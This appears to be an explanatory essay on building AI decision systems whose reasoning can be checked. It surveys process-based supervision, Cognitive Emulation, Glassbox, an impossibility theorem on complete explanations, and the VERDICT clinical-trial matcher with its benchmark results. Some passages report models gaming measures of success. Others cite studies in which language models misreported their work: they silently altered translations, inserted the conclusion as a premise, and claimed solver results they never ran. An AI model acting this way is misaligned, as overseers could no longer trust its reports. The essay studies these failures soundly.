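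Rudin limits her claim about accuracy to structured data. For images, she claims only that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. A borrower's email is not structured data, because it has no columns and what a word contributes depends on the words around it. So her evidence gives no reason to think that a short list of rules could replace a language model.

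Rudin's argument may still apply to part of the work. In a solver pipeline, it covers everything after the language model has written down the income and the instalments. Experiments are needed to measure how much accuracy is lost when a language model has to work this way.

### Judging the steps instead of the results

The research organisation Ought (2022) proposed a limit on how people train and check a system, and was less concerned with the kind of model used. In what Ought calls an outcome-based system, developers optimise the whole system at once and supervise only the final results. In a process-based system, they divide the task into parts that people understand and supervise the reasoning steps directly.

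One example is an adviser on business decisions such as hiring and product launches. An outcome-based adviser learns from returns, so its training favours whatever looks good in hindsight. A process-based adviser imitates actions that look good in advance to a human supervisor, who has AI tools to help evaluate them. A mixed adviser could imitate human choices but use a black-box forecast to pick between several that look equally sensible.

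Ought gives a short-term and a long-term reason for supervising a system's reasoning steps rather than its outcomes. In the short term, some tasks, such as long-range forecasting and policy decisions, have outcomes that nobody can observe in time to train on. Lending has a mild form of this problem, since a bank waits years to see whether a borrower repays and never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. In the long term, a powerful system trained to raise some measure of success may do so in ways its designers never wanted, possibly with catastrophic results. If people can also tell good steps from bad ones, it follows that they should supervise the steps.

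That last condition is the doubtful one. A supervisor's approval is also a measure, and a system trained to earn it will get better at making its steps look good, whether or not they are. Jacovi and Goldberg found the same fault in text generators trained on human explanations. The supervisor's AI tools help only if she can trust them. Another drawback is that she will reject correct steps that she cannot understand.

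Supervising steps also requires some data on outcomes. A loan officer can confirm that the program divided income by instalments and compared the result with 3, but needs repayment records to judge whether 3 is too strict.

*Thoughts on process-based supervision* traces the idea through Ought and the writer Holden Karnofsky to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. A January 2025 note adds that people now also call it MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The system is rewarded for one step at a time, while the person approving the step considers its longer-term effects. Training then never rewards a step that looked bad at the time but led to a good result later. This removes one way to game the results, but it does not ensure that the steps a model writes down are the ones that produced its answer.

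### Keeping count of what nobody understands

*Cognitive Emulation* (2023), by the London AI safety start-up Conjecture, proposes to limit what a system is able to do. A chess program, for example, would play well because it reasons about the game as strong human players do. Conjecture did not aim to simulate neurons. A component could be a neural network or ordinary code, provided that it did what the matching step of human thought would do and nothing unaccounted for went on in the background.

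The company uses the word "Magic" for computation that works although nobody knows how. Designers should use as little of it as they can, and record where and why they use it. The model for this is Rust, a programming language that prevents certain memory errors by default. A programmer who needs to switch off this protection has to mark that code with the keyword "unsafe", so everyone knows where to look when something breaks.

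Conjecture argues that nobody can tell in advance what a large model will be able to do. People discovered many of GPT-3's abilities long after its release. Laws and institutions are designed for agents with roughly human abilities. Conjecture believes that a system assembled from understood steps of human reasoning would stay within that range and fail in familiar ways. It concludes that developers should build such systems instead of ever larger black boxes. Conjecture would consider such a system successful if it could take a person's place in any procedure without drastically changing how the procedure works.

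The argument's weak point is that it infers limited abilities from understood parts. A single large language model among twenty plain steps could supply most of a system's ability and most of its unexpected behavior. Speed also matters, because a bank's procedures for supervision and appeal are designed for a loan officer who decides a few dozen applications. A program that reasons exactly like that officer but decides a million overnight would still pass a narrow version of the substitution test.

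Conjecture concedes that Cognitive Emulation is a slower path to general AI. It gives the example of Deep Blue, a chess computer that took a lot of specialised human work and was far weaker than the later AlphaZero, which is in some sense simpler. Conjecture also concedes that Cognitive Emulation would not stop a malicious user. The company withheld most of the technical detail on the grounds that other developers were racing to build the most powerful systems they could. That may have been prudent, but it left outsiders unable to check whether the design would keep a system's abilities within bounds.

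Five months later, Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) set out a somewhat more concrete plan. Developers would build libraries of small AI routines for human-level tasks, use language models "sparingly", keep a person involved, and avoid both autonomous agents and unlimited scaling. Such systems would, by design, be less powerful than a superintelligence. The company expected the main risk to shift from systems pursuing the wrong goals to people misusing systems. Neither post reports a test of a working system, and the idea that abilities can be bounded this way remains a hope, as the first post called it.

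### Fixing the reasoning before the case arrives

In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026), Manuele Leonelli, a statistician at IE University in Madrid, accepts Rudin's criticism of explanations but thinks her remedy no longer works. He argues that public bodies and hospitals already rely on language models, and that "one cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree". His proposed design, Glassbox, keeps the language model but doesn't let it make the decision.

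The decision would come from a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows, where each variable has a table of probabilities describing how it depends on those pointing to it. Experts and legal authorities fix the network before any case arrives. A language model then reads the documents and proposes a value for each variable. The network computes the probability of each outcome and checks whether the proposed values fit together. If they don't, the language model rereads the documents with a narrower question. Once the values are consistent, another language model puts the result into prose.

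In Leonelli's example, someone applies for a benefit. The language model assigns a high probability to the applicant being unemployed, but it also finds weak signs of a regular income. These two facts depend on each other in the network, so the system flags the conflict and has the model re-examine evidence such as bank statements and freelance contracts. This time it finds no income. The final record gives a probability of 0.91 for unemployment, 0.97 for residency, 0.88 for sufficient contributions, 0.83 for having no income, and 0.87 for eligibility. An applicant can point to the exact entry she disputes.

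A reader can also dispute the arithmetic. If the law requires all four conditions, the probability of eligibility can't exceed 0.83, the probability of the least certain condition. Leonelli made up the scenario, and the conditions may not all be strict requirements. But nobody could raise this question about a chatbot's paragraph saying that the applicant probably qualifies.

Leonelli wants the network to treat what the language model extracts as evidence, never as established fact. Suppose that 20% of applicants have undeclared income, which is odds of 1 to 4, and that the model is four times as likely to report such income when it exists as when it doesn't. A report then multiplies the odds by four:

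$$\frac{1}{4} \times 4 = 1$$

The probability rises to 50%, whereas it would have risen to 100% if the system had taken the report as fact. The "four times" figure is hard to find because a language model produces probabilities for the next token, not for whether someone has an income. Leonelli says nobody yet has a sound way to convert one into the other.

He says he hasn't built the system and doesn't know exactly when the repeated questioning should stop or who should settle disagreements between the experts who draw the network. He also warns that a badly drawn network would produce records that are orderly and consistent but wrong, and that officials might trust these records more than they would trust a chatbot.

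### Objections and replies

The most practical objection is that if free-form systems are more capable or cheaper to build, developers and companies that accept limits will lose to competitors that don't. Conjecture's slower path faces this risk. Rudin describes a commercial version of the problem, in which a company can charge for every prediction from a secret model, but no one will pay for three rules that fit on a card. Interpretable models also take more expert time, and finding the best one can be very hard computationally.

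Rudin proposes two possible regulations. The stronger would forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Both would address companies that sell black boxes only for their secrecy, but neither would prevent the use of a black box that performs better, and competitive pressure is greatest in that case. A regulator would then have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a readable decision, a question Rudin's argument is meant to avoid.

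Another objection is that nobody can write rules for many tasks, such as recognising a face or making sense of a rambling letter. CORELS partly answers this by learning its rules from data, but the data must already be organised into columns. In *Explaining Explaining*, Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues respond by using machine learning only for movement and raw perception, where they think nobody needs an explanation of, for example, how a robot keeps its balance. They build reasoning and decisions from explicit knowledge.

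Perception can decide a case, though. Rudin mentions a neural network for X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on some images and indicated the type of machine, not anything about the patient. A hospital that regarded image reading as mere perception could have passed this error into a perfectly explicit diagnosis. (Rudin grants that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed it.)

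Probably the most serious objection is that a tidy sequence of steps can hide opaque work inside each one. In the demonstration by Nirenburg and colleagues, a man asks two simulated robots to find his lost keys. Panels show how the robots interpreted his request, why they asked where he last saw the keys, and what they plan to do next. The panels leave out the parts that rely on machine learning, including how the robots search a space. If a robot had driven past the keys, the panels would show that it searched the area and found nothing, but not why it missed them.

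Leonelli finds the same problem in his own design. A language model may consistently miss the passages that show that a legal condition is met, perhaps because applicants describe it in unexpected ways. In the worst case, the network would rate the condition as more likely when the documents contain no sign of it. The network's structure would not reveal the mistake. Some concepts may also be impossible to represent as a variable.

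Conjecture would respond by labelling such steps, as Rust programmers label unsafe code. A label shows auditors where to test but doesn't make the step any clearer. Labelling helps most when a person can check a step's result without knowing how the system reached it. If a language model extracts "instalments: 12,000 a year", anyone with the application can confirm the figure in seconds. If it extracts "applicant is reliable", they have nothing to compare it with, and almost the whole decision happens in the opaque step. So for the limits to be effective, designers have to choose opaque steps whose results people can check.

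Critics also ask why machines should meet a standard that people don't. Much human reasoning is opaque to the person doing it, and people often construct their reasons afterwards. Conjecture admits that a lot of human intuition would count as Magic, and the physicians Clancey questioned often couldn't justify rules they followed every day. This is especially awkward for Cognitive Emulation, because someone must find out what makes humans good at chess before building a program that is good for the same reasons.

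Conjecture's defence is that people have long experience of when human thinking works tolerably well and how it goes wrong. It doesn't claim that human thinking is especially safe. A bank gives its officers a written rule and makes them record the figures, so that a colleague can check a decision without relying on the officer's self-knowledge. Limits on a program likewise let others check its decisions. The comparison with people therefore supports requiring reasons that others can test against the file, but not demanding a complete account of a system's inner workings.

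### A proof that four conditions cannot hold together

In 2026 two mathematicians gave a formal argument that a complete account is often impossible. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that an AI system and its explanation can't meet all of these conditions at once:

- *Complexity of the environment:* the true relation between inputs and outputs, in the setting where the system works, is complex.
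- *Good performance:* the system performs well enough.
- *Interpretability:* people can understand the explanation.
- *Complete faithfulness:* the explanation is completely faithful to the system's behaviour.

Suzuki and Wang define each condition precisely so that they can prove results about it. For complexity, they use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given answer when it receives the question. The digits 01 repeated a million times have low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. For performance, they measure how much probability the system gives to the right answers. An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program can read it and compute the probability of every possible output to any desired precision. Interpretability is hard to define, so they require only that the explanation be short, which any interpretable explanation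 must be.

Write $Q(y \mid x)$ for the probability the system gives to answer $y$ on question $x$, $|e_x|$ for the number of characters in the explanation of its behaviour on $x$, $L$ for the most bits any character takes up, and $C(y \mid x)$ for the complexity of the answer. Then, measured in bits:

$$-\log_2 Q(y \mid x) + L|e_x| + 2\log_2(L|e_x| + 1) \;\geq\; C(y \mid x) + c$$

The constant $c$ is the same for every system, question and answer.

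The proof turns the explanation into part of a program. Because the explanation is completely faithful, a computer can use it to work out the probability of every answer. It can then assign shorter code words to likelier answers, using a standard method that keeps the code word for $y$ to about $-\log_2 Q(y \mid x)$ bits. A fixed decoder can recover $y$ from the explanation and the code word, so the three together form a program that prints $y$. The extra logarithm accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends. By definition, no program that prints $y$ can be shorter than $C(y \mid x)$, so the total length of these parts must be at least $C(y \mid x)$. Averaging over questions and answers gives the general result. When answers are complex and the system predicts them well, the code words are short, so the explanation has to be long.

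As an extreme example, suppose the right answer to some question is always the same string of a million random digits. A system that has stored the string can answer correctly every time, but a complete explanation of what the system does must contain the string in some form.

Suzuki and Wang conclude that in most applications of large models people should give up complete faithfulness and explain only the parts of the behaviour that matter. They add that regulators should assume AI explanations will always be incomplete. The inequality is proven, but applying it to chatbots depends on an assumption that they acknowledge they can't verify, because nobody can compute the complexity of the environment. If answers are hard to compress merely because they are unpredictable, even the best system will give them low probabilities, so the code words will be long and the explanation can stay short.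 The theorem therefore matters only where good prediction is possible but no short program achieves it. Suzuki and Wang regard language as such a case because nobody had generated good text by computer before large models existed, which suggests they are right but doesn't prove it.

They also observe that a model's weights are a complete explanation that no one could read. Reading the weights of a small model, with seven billion of them compressed to four bits each, would take about seven years, day and night. Their theorem doesn't show that every faithful explanation must be anywhere near that long. A program can always print an answer by quoting it, so an answer's complexity is never much greater than its length. The inequality can therefore require a very long explanation for a picture, but not much more than a page for a one-page reply, unless the explanation must also reproduce the numbers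 inside the network.

The limit may not apply to a narrow system. The loan program outputs only "approve" or "refuse", so no single decision is complex. A million decisions treated as one long output could be more complex, but the three-times rule would still describe all of them in one line. The environment therefore fails the complexity condition, and the other three conditions can hold together. Suzuki and Wang accept this for simple environments. They also accept that where a weaker, simpler model is good enough, people may be able to explain it completely.

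Their test of faithfulness considers only outputs. A description that used race to reproduce every COMPAS score would pass even if COMPAS never used race, but Rudin would call it unfaithful. The theorem also does not limit explanations that are true but partial, such as a correct list of the pivotal conditions in one case.

Rudin starts from much the same observation as Suzuki and Wang, that a perfect explanation of a black box would amount to the model itself. They keep the model and accept an incomplete explanation, while she replaces the model. Which approach is right depends on whether a short program can do the task well. A short program can decide whether 2.5 is less than 3, but nobody has found one that can read borrowers' letters.

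## A traceable decision pipeline built and tested in full: matching patients to clinical trials

A solver pipeline avoids this choice by having a language model do the reading and a solver make the decision. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (September 2026) describes a complete pipeline of this kind, called VERDICT, and tests both its decisions and its explanations. Researchers at Stanford, UCLA, Emory University and the Mayo Clinic built VERDICT to decide whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial, a study that tests a treatment on volunteers.

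Every trial has its own list of requirements, and patient records seldom cover all of them. A patient wrongly refused may lose the last treatment open to them. More than half a million trials are on the public register ClinicalTrials.gov, yet nearly 80% of trials miss their recruitment targets or deadlines, according to *SatIR* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026). VERDICT takes its method of translating trials into logic from the search system that paper describes.

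### Four parts of an accountable decision

The VERDICT paper defines an accountable decision maker as a function with three inputs and four outputs:

$$\text{DECIDE}(y, x, \Pi) = (d, \gamma, \rho, \delta)$$

The inputs are the requirements $y$, the case $x$, and a set of policies $\Pi$, which are rules for treating facts that the record leaves out. The outputs are:

- the decision $d$, which is "eligible" or "ineligible"
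- the derivation $\gamma$, the logical steps from the inputs to the decision
- the assumptions $\rho$, values that the decision relies on although neither the record nor the policies establish them
- the pivotal conditions $\delta$, whose change would reverse the decision

A patient can use each output differently. For instance, she can replace an assumption with a test result or find the step in the derivation that misstates her diagnosis.

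The definition leads to a test. If a system names the conditions that would reverse its decision, then changing those conditions should reverse it. The developers call this property *self-faithfulness* and measure it with a reversal rate:

$$\text{PivotalFlipRate} = \frac{1}{|M_\delta|}\sum_{j \in M_\delta} \mathbf{1}[\,d_j \neq d'_j\,]$$

Here $M_\delta$ is the set of test cases, $d_j$ is the original decision on case $j$, and $d'_j$ is the system's decision after someone changes the pivotal conditions it named. The test doesn't require knowing the right answers because it compares a system only with itself, so a perfect score is no evidence of good decisions. For example, a lender that refused everyone born on a Tuesday would score 1 if it gave that as the reason.

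### How VERDICT reaches a decision

VERDICT first uses a language model to translate the trial's requirements into logic. Zhou and colleagues had found that a model makes too many mistakes when it translates a whole trial at once, so they divided the job into three stages. The model first rewrites the text as separate, self-contained requirements, reversing each exclusion to make it a requirement. It then links the medical terms to SNOMED CT, a standard vocabulary of more than 350,000 concepts. Finally, it writes the logic one requirement at a time, and the system checks each piece before adding it. The logic for a typical trial is about 360 lines long. In VERDICT, each condition is also linked to the text it came from.

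The model then reads the patient's record, looking only for facts that this trial asks about. It marks every condition in one of three ways:

- *Observed* means that the record settles the condition, and the entry includes the evidence.
- *Imputed* means that the record doesn't settle it but a policy supplies a value, and the entry includes the basis for that value.
- *Unresolved* means that neither the record nor a policy supplies a value.

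As an example of a policy, Zhou and colleagues assume that doctors will record any fact that is important enough. If a patient's record contains only the word "appendicitis", she may still match a trial for acute appendicitis, since a doctor could easily leave out "acute", but not one for ruptured suppurative appendicitis, which a doctor would surely have written down. A language model judges how important each fact is, so this step is opaque, but the system records the judgment and an expert can overrule it.

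The extracted facts sometimes contradict each other in ways that could easily have gone unnoticed in ordinary prose. For example, a record might appear to show that a patient has a condition now and also that she has never had it. In about 27% of pairs in one of the two benchmarks, the software responded to such a contradiction by calling the language model again to reread the record and propose the smallest correction.

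Z3, a solver made by Microsoft, then checks whether the trial's requirements and the patient's facts can all be true at once. If they can, the patient is eligible. Z3 can give an unresolved condition any value consistent with the rest.

VERDICT finds the pivotal conditions with a second kind of solver, MaxSMT, which must satisfy every "hard" condition and breaks as few "soft" ones as possible. For an ineligible patient, the trial's requirements are hard and the patient's facts are soft, and the facts that the solver has to drop are the pivotal conditions. For an eligible patient, VERDICT looks for the smallest change in the facts and assumptions that would violate the trial's requirements.

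At the end, a language model puts the result into words. It has to pass on the decision unchanged.

### A patient at stage III

Suppose a trial accepts people with stage IV cancer who are at least 18 and whose creatinine is at most 1.5. (Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly.) The patient has stage III cancer and is 62. Her record doesn't include a creatinine result, and no policy covers missing laboratory values. The requirements $\phi$ and the known facts $S$ are then:

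$$\phi = (\text{stage} = \text{IV}) \wedge (\text{age} \geq 18) \wedge (\text{creatinine} \leq 1.5)$$

$$S = (\text{stage} = \text{III}) \wedge (\text{age} = 62)$$

The solver tries to satisfy $\phi \wedge S$. A cancer can't be at stage III and stage IV at once, so the solver reports "unsatisfiable", and the decision is "ineligible". The derivation consists of the trial's stage IV requirement and the patient's recorded stage III.

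Next, MaxSMT treats $\phi$ as hard and gives each fact in $S$ a weight of 1. It can keep her age, but keeping her stage would break a hard requirement. The best solution therefore drops only the fact about her stage and sets the stage to IV, so her stage is the pivotal condition. The solution also needs a value for creatinine, say 1.0, and this becomes an assumption. The solver could also have picked 0.8, so VERDICT reports the requirement, "at most 1.5", instead of the number.

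The explanation for her case would be that she is ineligible because the trial requires stage IV cancer and hers is stage III. If it progressed to stage IV, she would qualify provided that her creatinine was at most 1.5, which her record doesn't establish. Rerunning the solver with stage IV confirms this.

Rerunning it with stage II does not, although "stage = III" is also false in that case. The paper formally defines the changed case only as one where the pivotal conditions no longer hold, which is too loose for a condition with more than two possible values. The guarantee also needs the value that the solver chose, which the developers did supply in their experiments.

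The explanation would change if the hospital counted unreported laboratory results as failures. VERDICT would then mark the creatinine as imputed and too high. The solver would have to drop two facts to make her eligible, so the pivotal conditions would be her stage and her creatinine together.

Now suppose that her cancer does progress and VERDICT declares her eligible, with no policy on creatinine. A different stage, a creatinine above 1.5 or an age under 18 would each be enough to exclude her. The method gives all three the same weight, so it may name an age under 18, which is impossible for a woman of 62, before it names her creatinine. The developers describe similarly arbitrary results in the list of assumptions. When a trial accepts either of two conditions and the record mentions neither, the solver assumes whichever one its search happens to select. The list may also contain values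 that have no effect on the decision. A different version of the solver might produce different entries, though the decision would be the same.

### A valid derivation of a wrong decision

Suppose the language model had mistranslated "stage IV" as "stage III or higher". The patient would then meet the stage and age requirements, and the solver could assume an acceptable creatinine. It would return "satisfiable", and VERDICT would classify her as eligible, although the real trial doesn't accept her. Every step of the derivation would be valid. VERDICT would even pass the reversal test, because changing her cancer to stage II would make her ineligible under the mistranslated rule.

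For this reason, the VERDICT paper claims that the system is accountable "by construction" only relative to the formal representation. Its proof covers the decision, the derivation, the assumptions and the pivotal conditions after translation, but not the translation itself or the prose that a language model writes at the end.

A reader could still catch this mistake by following the link from "stage III or higher" to the trial's own words. An omission is harder to catch. The developers found at least 4 trials out of 40 where the translation included only part of a numerical range, such as "at least 18" for "aged 18 to 65". The explanation for a 70-year-old patient would list the age requirement as met without mentioning an upper limit.

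To estimate how often translation goes wrong, the developers had a separate language model audit 348 requirements from those 40 trials. The model classified 1,088 of the 1,092 individual conditions as preserving the meaning of the text (99.6%). But a requirement often combines several conditions, and the model classified only 328 of the 348 requirements as fully correct (94.3%). The 20 faulty requirements average one for every two trials, not counting the incomplete ranges. The most common faults were wrong nesting or conditional structure (8) and mishandled negation (7).

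The auditing model may have missed some errors. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translate 303 logic problems from English into Lean, a language in which a program can check proofs. DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" in one problem as a design that Max adores. It mentioned the substitution in its chain of thought, but the language model used as a judge didn't detect the change in meaning.

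Kim and colleagues also had models settle the translation before writing the proof. In 107 of 909 runs, GPT-5 added premises at the proof stage that weren't in the translation, most often the conclusion it was supposed to prove. VERDICT avoids this problem because a solver makes the decision and can't add premises. DeepSeek-R1 rarely changed anything at the proof stage. Its errors were in the translation, and the proofs that followed from them were consistent, a kind of failure that VERDICT's guarantee doesn't cover.

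*Know Your Limits* (2026) found the same problem with legal texts. Models added premises that had no basis in the source, such as survival obligations, which are duties that continue after a contract ends. Some models also presented a conclusion as the solver's result without running the solver, which gave a different answer when run. VERDICT avoids this second problem because its own software runs Z3.

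### How often the decisions were right

The developers compared VERDICT with four text-only matchers, in which a language model reads the record and the trial and makes the decision itself. LLMMatch is their own and uses the best of six prompts they tried. CoT LLM goes through the requirements one by one before deciding. ZSPM and TrialGPT come from earlier research. On one benchmark, they also tested a rival solver system, DLSC, which they adapted from *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (2025). DLSC breaks a problem into parts, chooses a solver for each, and has a language model write the solver's input.

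They report the results as F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of patients called eligible who really are, with recall $R$, the share of eligible patients whom the system finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The first benchmark has 552 patient-trial pairs, adapted from a 2016 collection for SIGIR, an information-retrieval conference. The second has 363 pairs from TREC 2021, a public evaluation of search systems.

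| Benchmark and language model | VERDICT | LLMMatch | CoT LLM | ZSPM | DLSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGIR, GPT-4.1 | 0.900 | 0.884 | 0.721 | 0.835 | – |
| SIGIR, GPT-4o | 0.836 | 0.769 | 0.773 | 0.806 | – |
| SIGIR, GPT-4o-mini | 0.754 | 0.476 | 0.599 | 0.691 | – |
| TREC, GPT-5-mini | 0.828 | 0.776 | 0.711 | 0.615 | 0.700 |
| TREC, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.587 | 0.704 | – | 0.700 |
| TREC, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.738 | 0.649 | 0.663 | – | 0.470 |

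TrialGPT, which the developers tested only on the SIGIR pairs, scored 0.359, 0.759 and 0.588 with the three models in the order shown.

VERDICT has the highest score in every row, so making the model translate into logic did not reduce accuracy here. But with GPT-4.1, the lead is too small to rely on. VERDICT alone was right on 8.2% of the pairs and LLMMatch alone on 5.8%, or about 45 pairs against 32, and the 95% intervals for their F1 scores overlap heavily. On the SIGIR pairs, VERDICT's lead over the best text-only matcher was 0.063 with GPT-4o-mini, 0.030 with GPT-4o and 0.016 with GPT-4.1. This is consistent with a solver helping most when the language model is weak, but three models are too few to establish a trend. All the models in the study were older or smaller than the best available when the study appeared.

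F1 also doesn't show which system misses more eligible patients. After the developers corrected some labels using a clinician's review, VERDICT with GPT-4.1 had a recall of 0.877 and LLMMatch had 0.924. VERDICT therefore missed about 12% of the eligible patients and LLMMatch about 8%, though VERDICT wrongly declared fewer patients eligible. The developers consider wrongly declaring someone ineligible the worse error, because nobody reviews a patient the system has ruled out. By that standard, LLMMatch did better in this comparison.

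The results for DLSC suggest that a solver isn't enough by itself. With GPT-5-mini, DLSC scored below both LLMMatch and CoT LLM, although it was designed for reasoning problems and its own developers might have adapted it better. The translation matters a great deal. When VERDICT's developers gave the small Qwen model extra training in formalisation, its F1 rose from 0.738 to 0.829, level with GPT-5-mini.

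The labels on the SIGIR pairs are a weak point. People had originally judged whether they would refer a patient to a trial, which is not the same as eligibility, so the developers had GPT-5 produce new labels. It judged each pair under five differently worded prompts, and the majority verdict became the label. All five verdicts agreed on 446 of the 552 pairs. The prompts included unnamed explanations from the five systems being compared, so the labels weren't fully independent of the systems they were used to score.

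A clinician checked 32 pairs, most of them from groups where the systems or the labels disagreed, and at first gave a different verdict from the panel on 15. After reading the panel's reasoning, the clinician changed four verdicts, called ten cases ambiguous, and stood by one. Most of the disagreement was about facts missing from the record, which the panel would leave for the screening visit but the clinician had been told to treat as not established.

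People made the TREC judgments, and the developers didn't use these pairs while building VERDICT. They drew a sample of 1,000 pairs but tested only the 363 whose trials already had a compiled program. This selection favoured VERDICT if complicated trials were harder to compile. They also ran GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 at minimal reasoning effort, which may have limited the text-only matchers more than a system that reasons with a solver.

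The patients in both benchmarks are synthetic. Half of the SIGIR records have 70 words or fewer. Real hospital records are much longer and contain repetitions and contradictions.

### When the record doesn't say

The developers traced by hand all 59 TREC decisions in which VERDICT with GPT-5-mini disagreed with the official label. They attributed 31 of the disagreements to missing evidence, where VERDICT parsed the requirement correctly but treated an unreported fact differently from the benchmark. In 14, the human judges seemed to have applied a looser standard than strict eligibility. Translation errors accounted for 10. Three involved requirements that could not be resolved from any record, and in one the trial's text came without its list of inclusion criteria.

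The solver caused none of the 59, and the developers could locate each error because the pipeline recorded its intermediate steps. There were at least 10 translation errors, since a mistranslation that happened to produce the expected answer would not be among the disagreements. Five of the 10 had changed the meaning of a condition, a fault the auditing model had found in only one of 348 requirements. The model may have missed others, or one badly translated trial may have affected several patients.

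One of the developers' examples shows the larger problem. A 65-year-old man became short of breath after a hip replacement, and the trial enrols people with a blood clot in the lung who are at intermediate risk. VERDICT classified him as eligible, although it could confirm only one inclusion requirement, that he was at least 18. It listed 12 items to check at the screening visit, including whether he had a clot. ZSPM, using the same language model, classified him as ineligible because his record lacked much of this information.

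Both answers are logically correct, but they differ over whether information missing from the record should count for or against the patient. The developers call that a value judgment. They warn that a strict policy would disadvantage people with sparse records, and that how much a record contains depends on language, insurance and whether someone sees the same doctor regularly. They couldn't measure the effect because synthetic patients have no such histories.

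If a hospital writes down a policy, a system should follow it. The developers tested how often LLMMatch and ZSPM reached the decision that an explicit policy required, using GPT-5-mini and GPT-5. Without access to the policy, the systems' decisions matched it in 62.8% to 70.2% of cases. Putting the rules in the prompt hardly helped, and LLMMatch did slightly worse with both models. With a verified list of conditions and values added, agreement was 68.9% to 71.9%.

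In the last version of the test, the software also applied the policy to each missing fact, so the matcher only had to combine the results into a decision. Agreement was still between 71.4% and 81.1%. A solver makes no errors at this step, which is what the developers mean when they credit VERDICT with perfect consistency. The claim doesn't cover the earlier steps, where a language model still has to find the evidence, classify the condition and sometimes interpret the policy.

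### Removing the stated reason

The reversal test changes the facts of a case, unlike faithfulness tests that edit a model's chain of thought. The developers extracted the reasons a system gave for declaring patients ineligible. GPT-5 then made the smallest edits to each patient's record that would remove those reasons. A second call to GPT-5 rejected edited records that were incoherent, failed to remove the reasons or introduced a new reason for ineligibility. Finally, the original system decided the case again from the edited record.

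| System and language model | Decisions reversed | Estimate after a clinician's check (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| VERDICT, GPT-4.1 | 84.3% | 80.9% (56.0–95.0) |
| CoT LLM, GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 72.7% (65.0–82.3) |
| TrialGPT, GPT-4.1 | 61.1% | 55.3% (41.4–61.4) |
| CoT LLM, GPT-5 | 59.5% | 67.3% (56.3–83.7) |
| LLMMatch asked to list every change needed, GPT-4.1 | 57.7% | 55.8% (44.1–66.9) |
| LLMMatch, GPT-4.1 | 48.9% | 51.4% (39.8–67.9) |
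| ZSPM, GPT-4.1 | 26.6% | 24.1% (17.4–29.7) |

The text-only matchers reversed their decisions in only 26.6% to 65.0% of cases. Asking LLMMatch directly for the changes that would make the patient eligible raised its rate by less than nine percentage points.

A stated reason can be true even if changing it leaves the decision the same. Suppose the patient at stage III also had a creatinine of 2.0, and a matcher mentioned only her stage. If her stage changed, her creatinine would still make her ineligible, so the stated reason was real but incomplete. For a patient who acts on the explanation, an incomplete reason is as bad as a false one.

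Inside the formal representation, VERDICT's rate is provably 100%, and the VERDICT paper leaves it out of the main results table for this test. An appendix reports that the whole pipeline, in which the language model has to reread each edited record, reversed 327 of 388 decisions (84.3%). The developers attribute the failures mainly to errors in rewriting the records, which are a limitation of the test, and errors in rereading them, which result from VERDICT's reliance on a language model.

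The clinician's check makes the comparison much less certain. Only 7 of the 15 rewrites checked for VERDICT were valid, compared with 14 of 18 for LLMMatch. The clinician also found that in two of VERDICT's eight reversed decisions in that sample, the rewrite hadn't removed the stated obstacle, so those two reversals aren't evidence that the stated reason was the real one.

To allow for invalid rewrites, the developers estimated the rate that they would have seen among valid ones:

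$$\frac{p_{\text{flip}}\,N_F}{p_{\text{flip}}\,N_F + p_{\text{not}}\,N_{NF}}$$

$N_F$ and $N_{NF}$ are the numbers of reversed and unreversed decisions, and $p_{\text{flip}}$ and $p_{\text{not}}$ are the shares of each that the clinician found valid. For VERDICT, the formula gives $0.5 \times 218$ divided by $0.5 \times 218 + 0.429 \times 60$, or 80.9%. The shares come from eight reversed and seven unreversed decisions, so the interval is wide, from 56% to 95%. It lies far above ZSPM's interval but overlaps with CoT LLM's.

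VERDICT and LLMMatch both reversed 57% of their decisions on the valid rewrites in the clinician's sample. This doesn't show that they are equally faithful, because the developers deliberately drew similar numbers of reversed and unreversed cases for every system, so all the raw percentages were bound to be near half. The experiment also tested only changes from ineligible to eligible, so it provides no evidence about the odder pivotal conditions that the solver may choose for eligible patients.

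### Which explanations a clinician preferred

The developers also had a clinician compare explanations without being told which system had produced them. The clinician preferred VERDICT's explanation to ZSPM's in 13 of 16 comparisons and rated the other three as ties. In another 16 comparisons, the clinician preferred VERDICT's explanation 11 times and LLMMatch's three times, with two ties. On a scale of 1 to 5, the clinician gave VERDICT 5.00 for actionability and ZSPM 3.12. Their scores for covering the relevant requirements were much closer, at 5.00 and 4.69.

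The clinician was a coauthor of the paper who knew the aims of the research and may have recognised VERDICT's style. The developers had also chosen the cases by outcome. According to the labels, each sample contained four pairs that both systems got right, four that only VERDICT got right, four that only its rival got right, and four that both got wrong. VERDICT was therefore wrong on half of each sample, but on only about a tenth of all the SIGIR pairs. If the results are weighted to match the full set and ties count as half a win, VERDICT's win rate is 88% against ZSPM and 84% against LLMMatch, but the intervals are wide.

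This selection shows how the clinician responded to wrong decisions. In the 16 comparisons where VERDICT's decision differed from the label, its explanation won 13, tied one and lost two. In the 16 where its decision matched the label, its explanation won 11, tied four and lost one. The developers reasonably conclude that the clinician was not simply rewarding correct decisions. But if the labels are correct, the clinician also favored VERDICT's explanations about as often when its decisions were wrong as when they were right. Elsewhere the developers warn that a solver's trace can look like a formal proof and lead a reviewer to check the extracted evidence less carefully.

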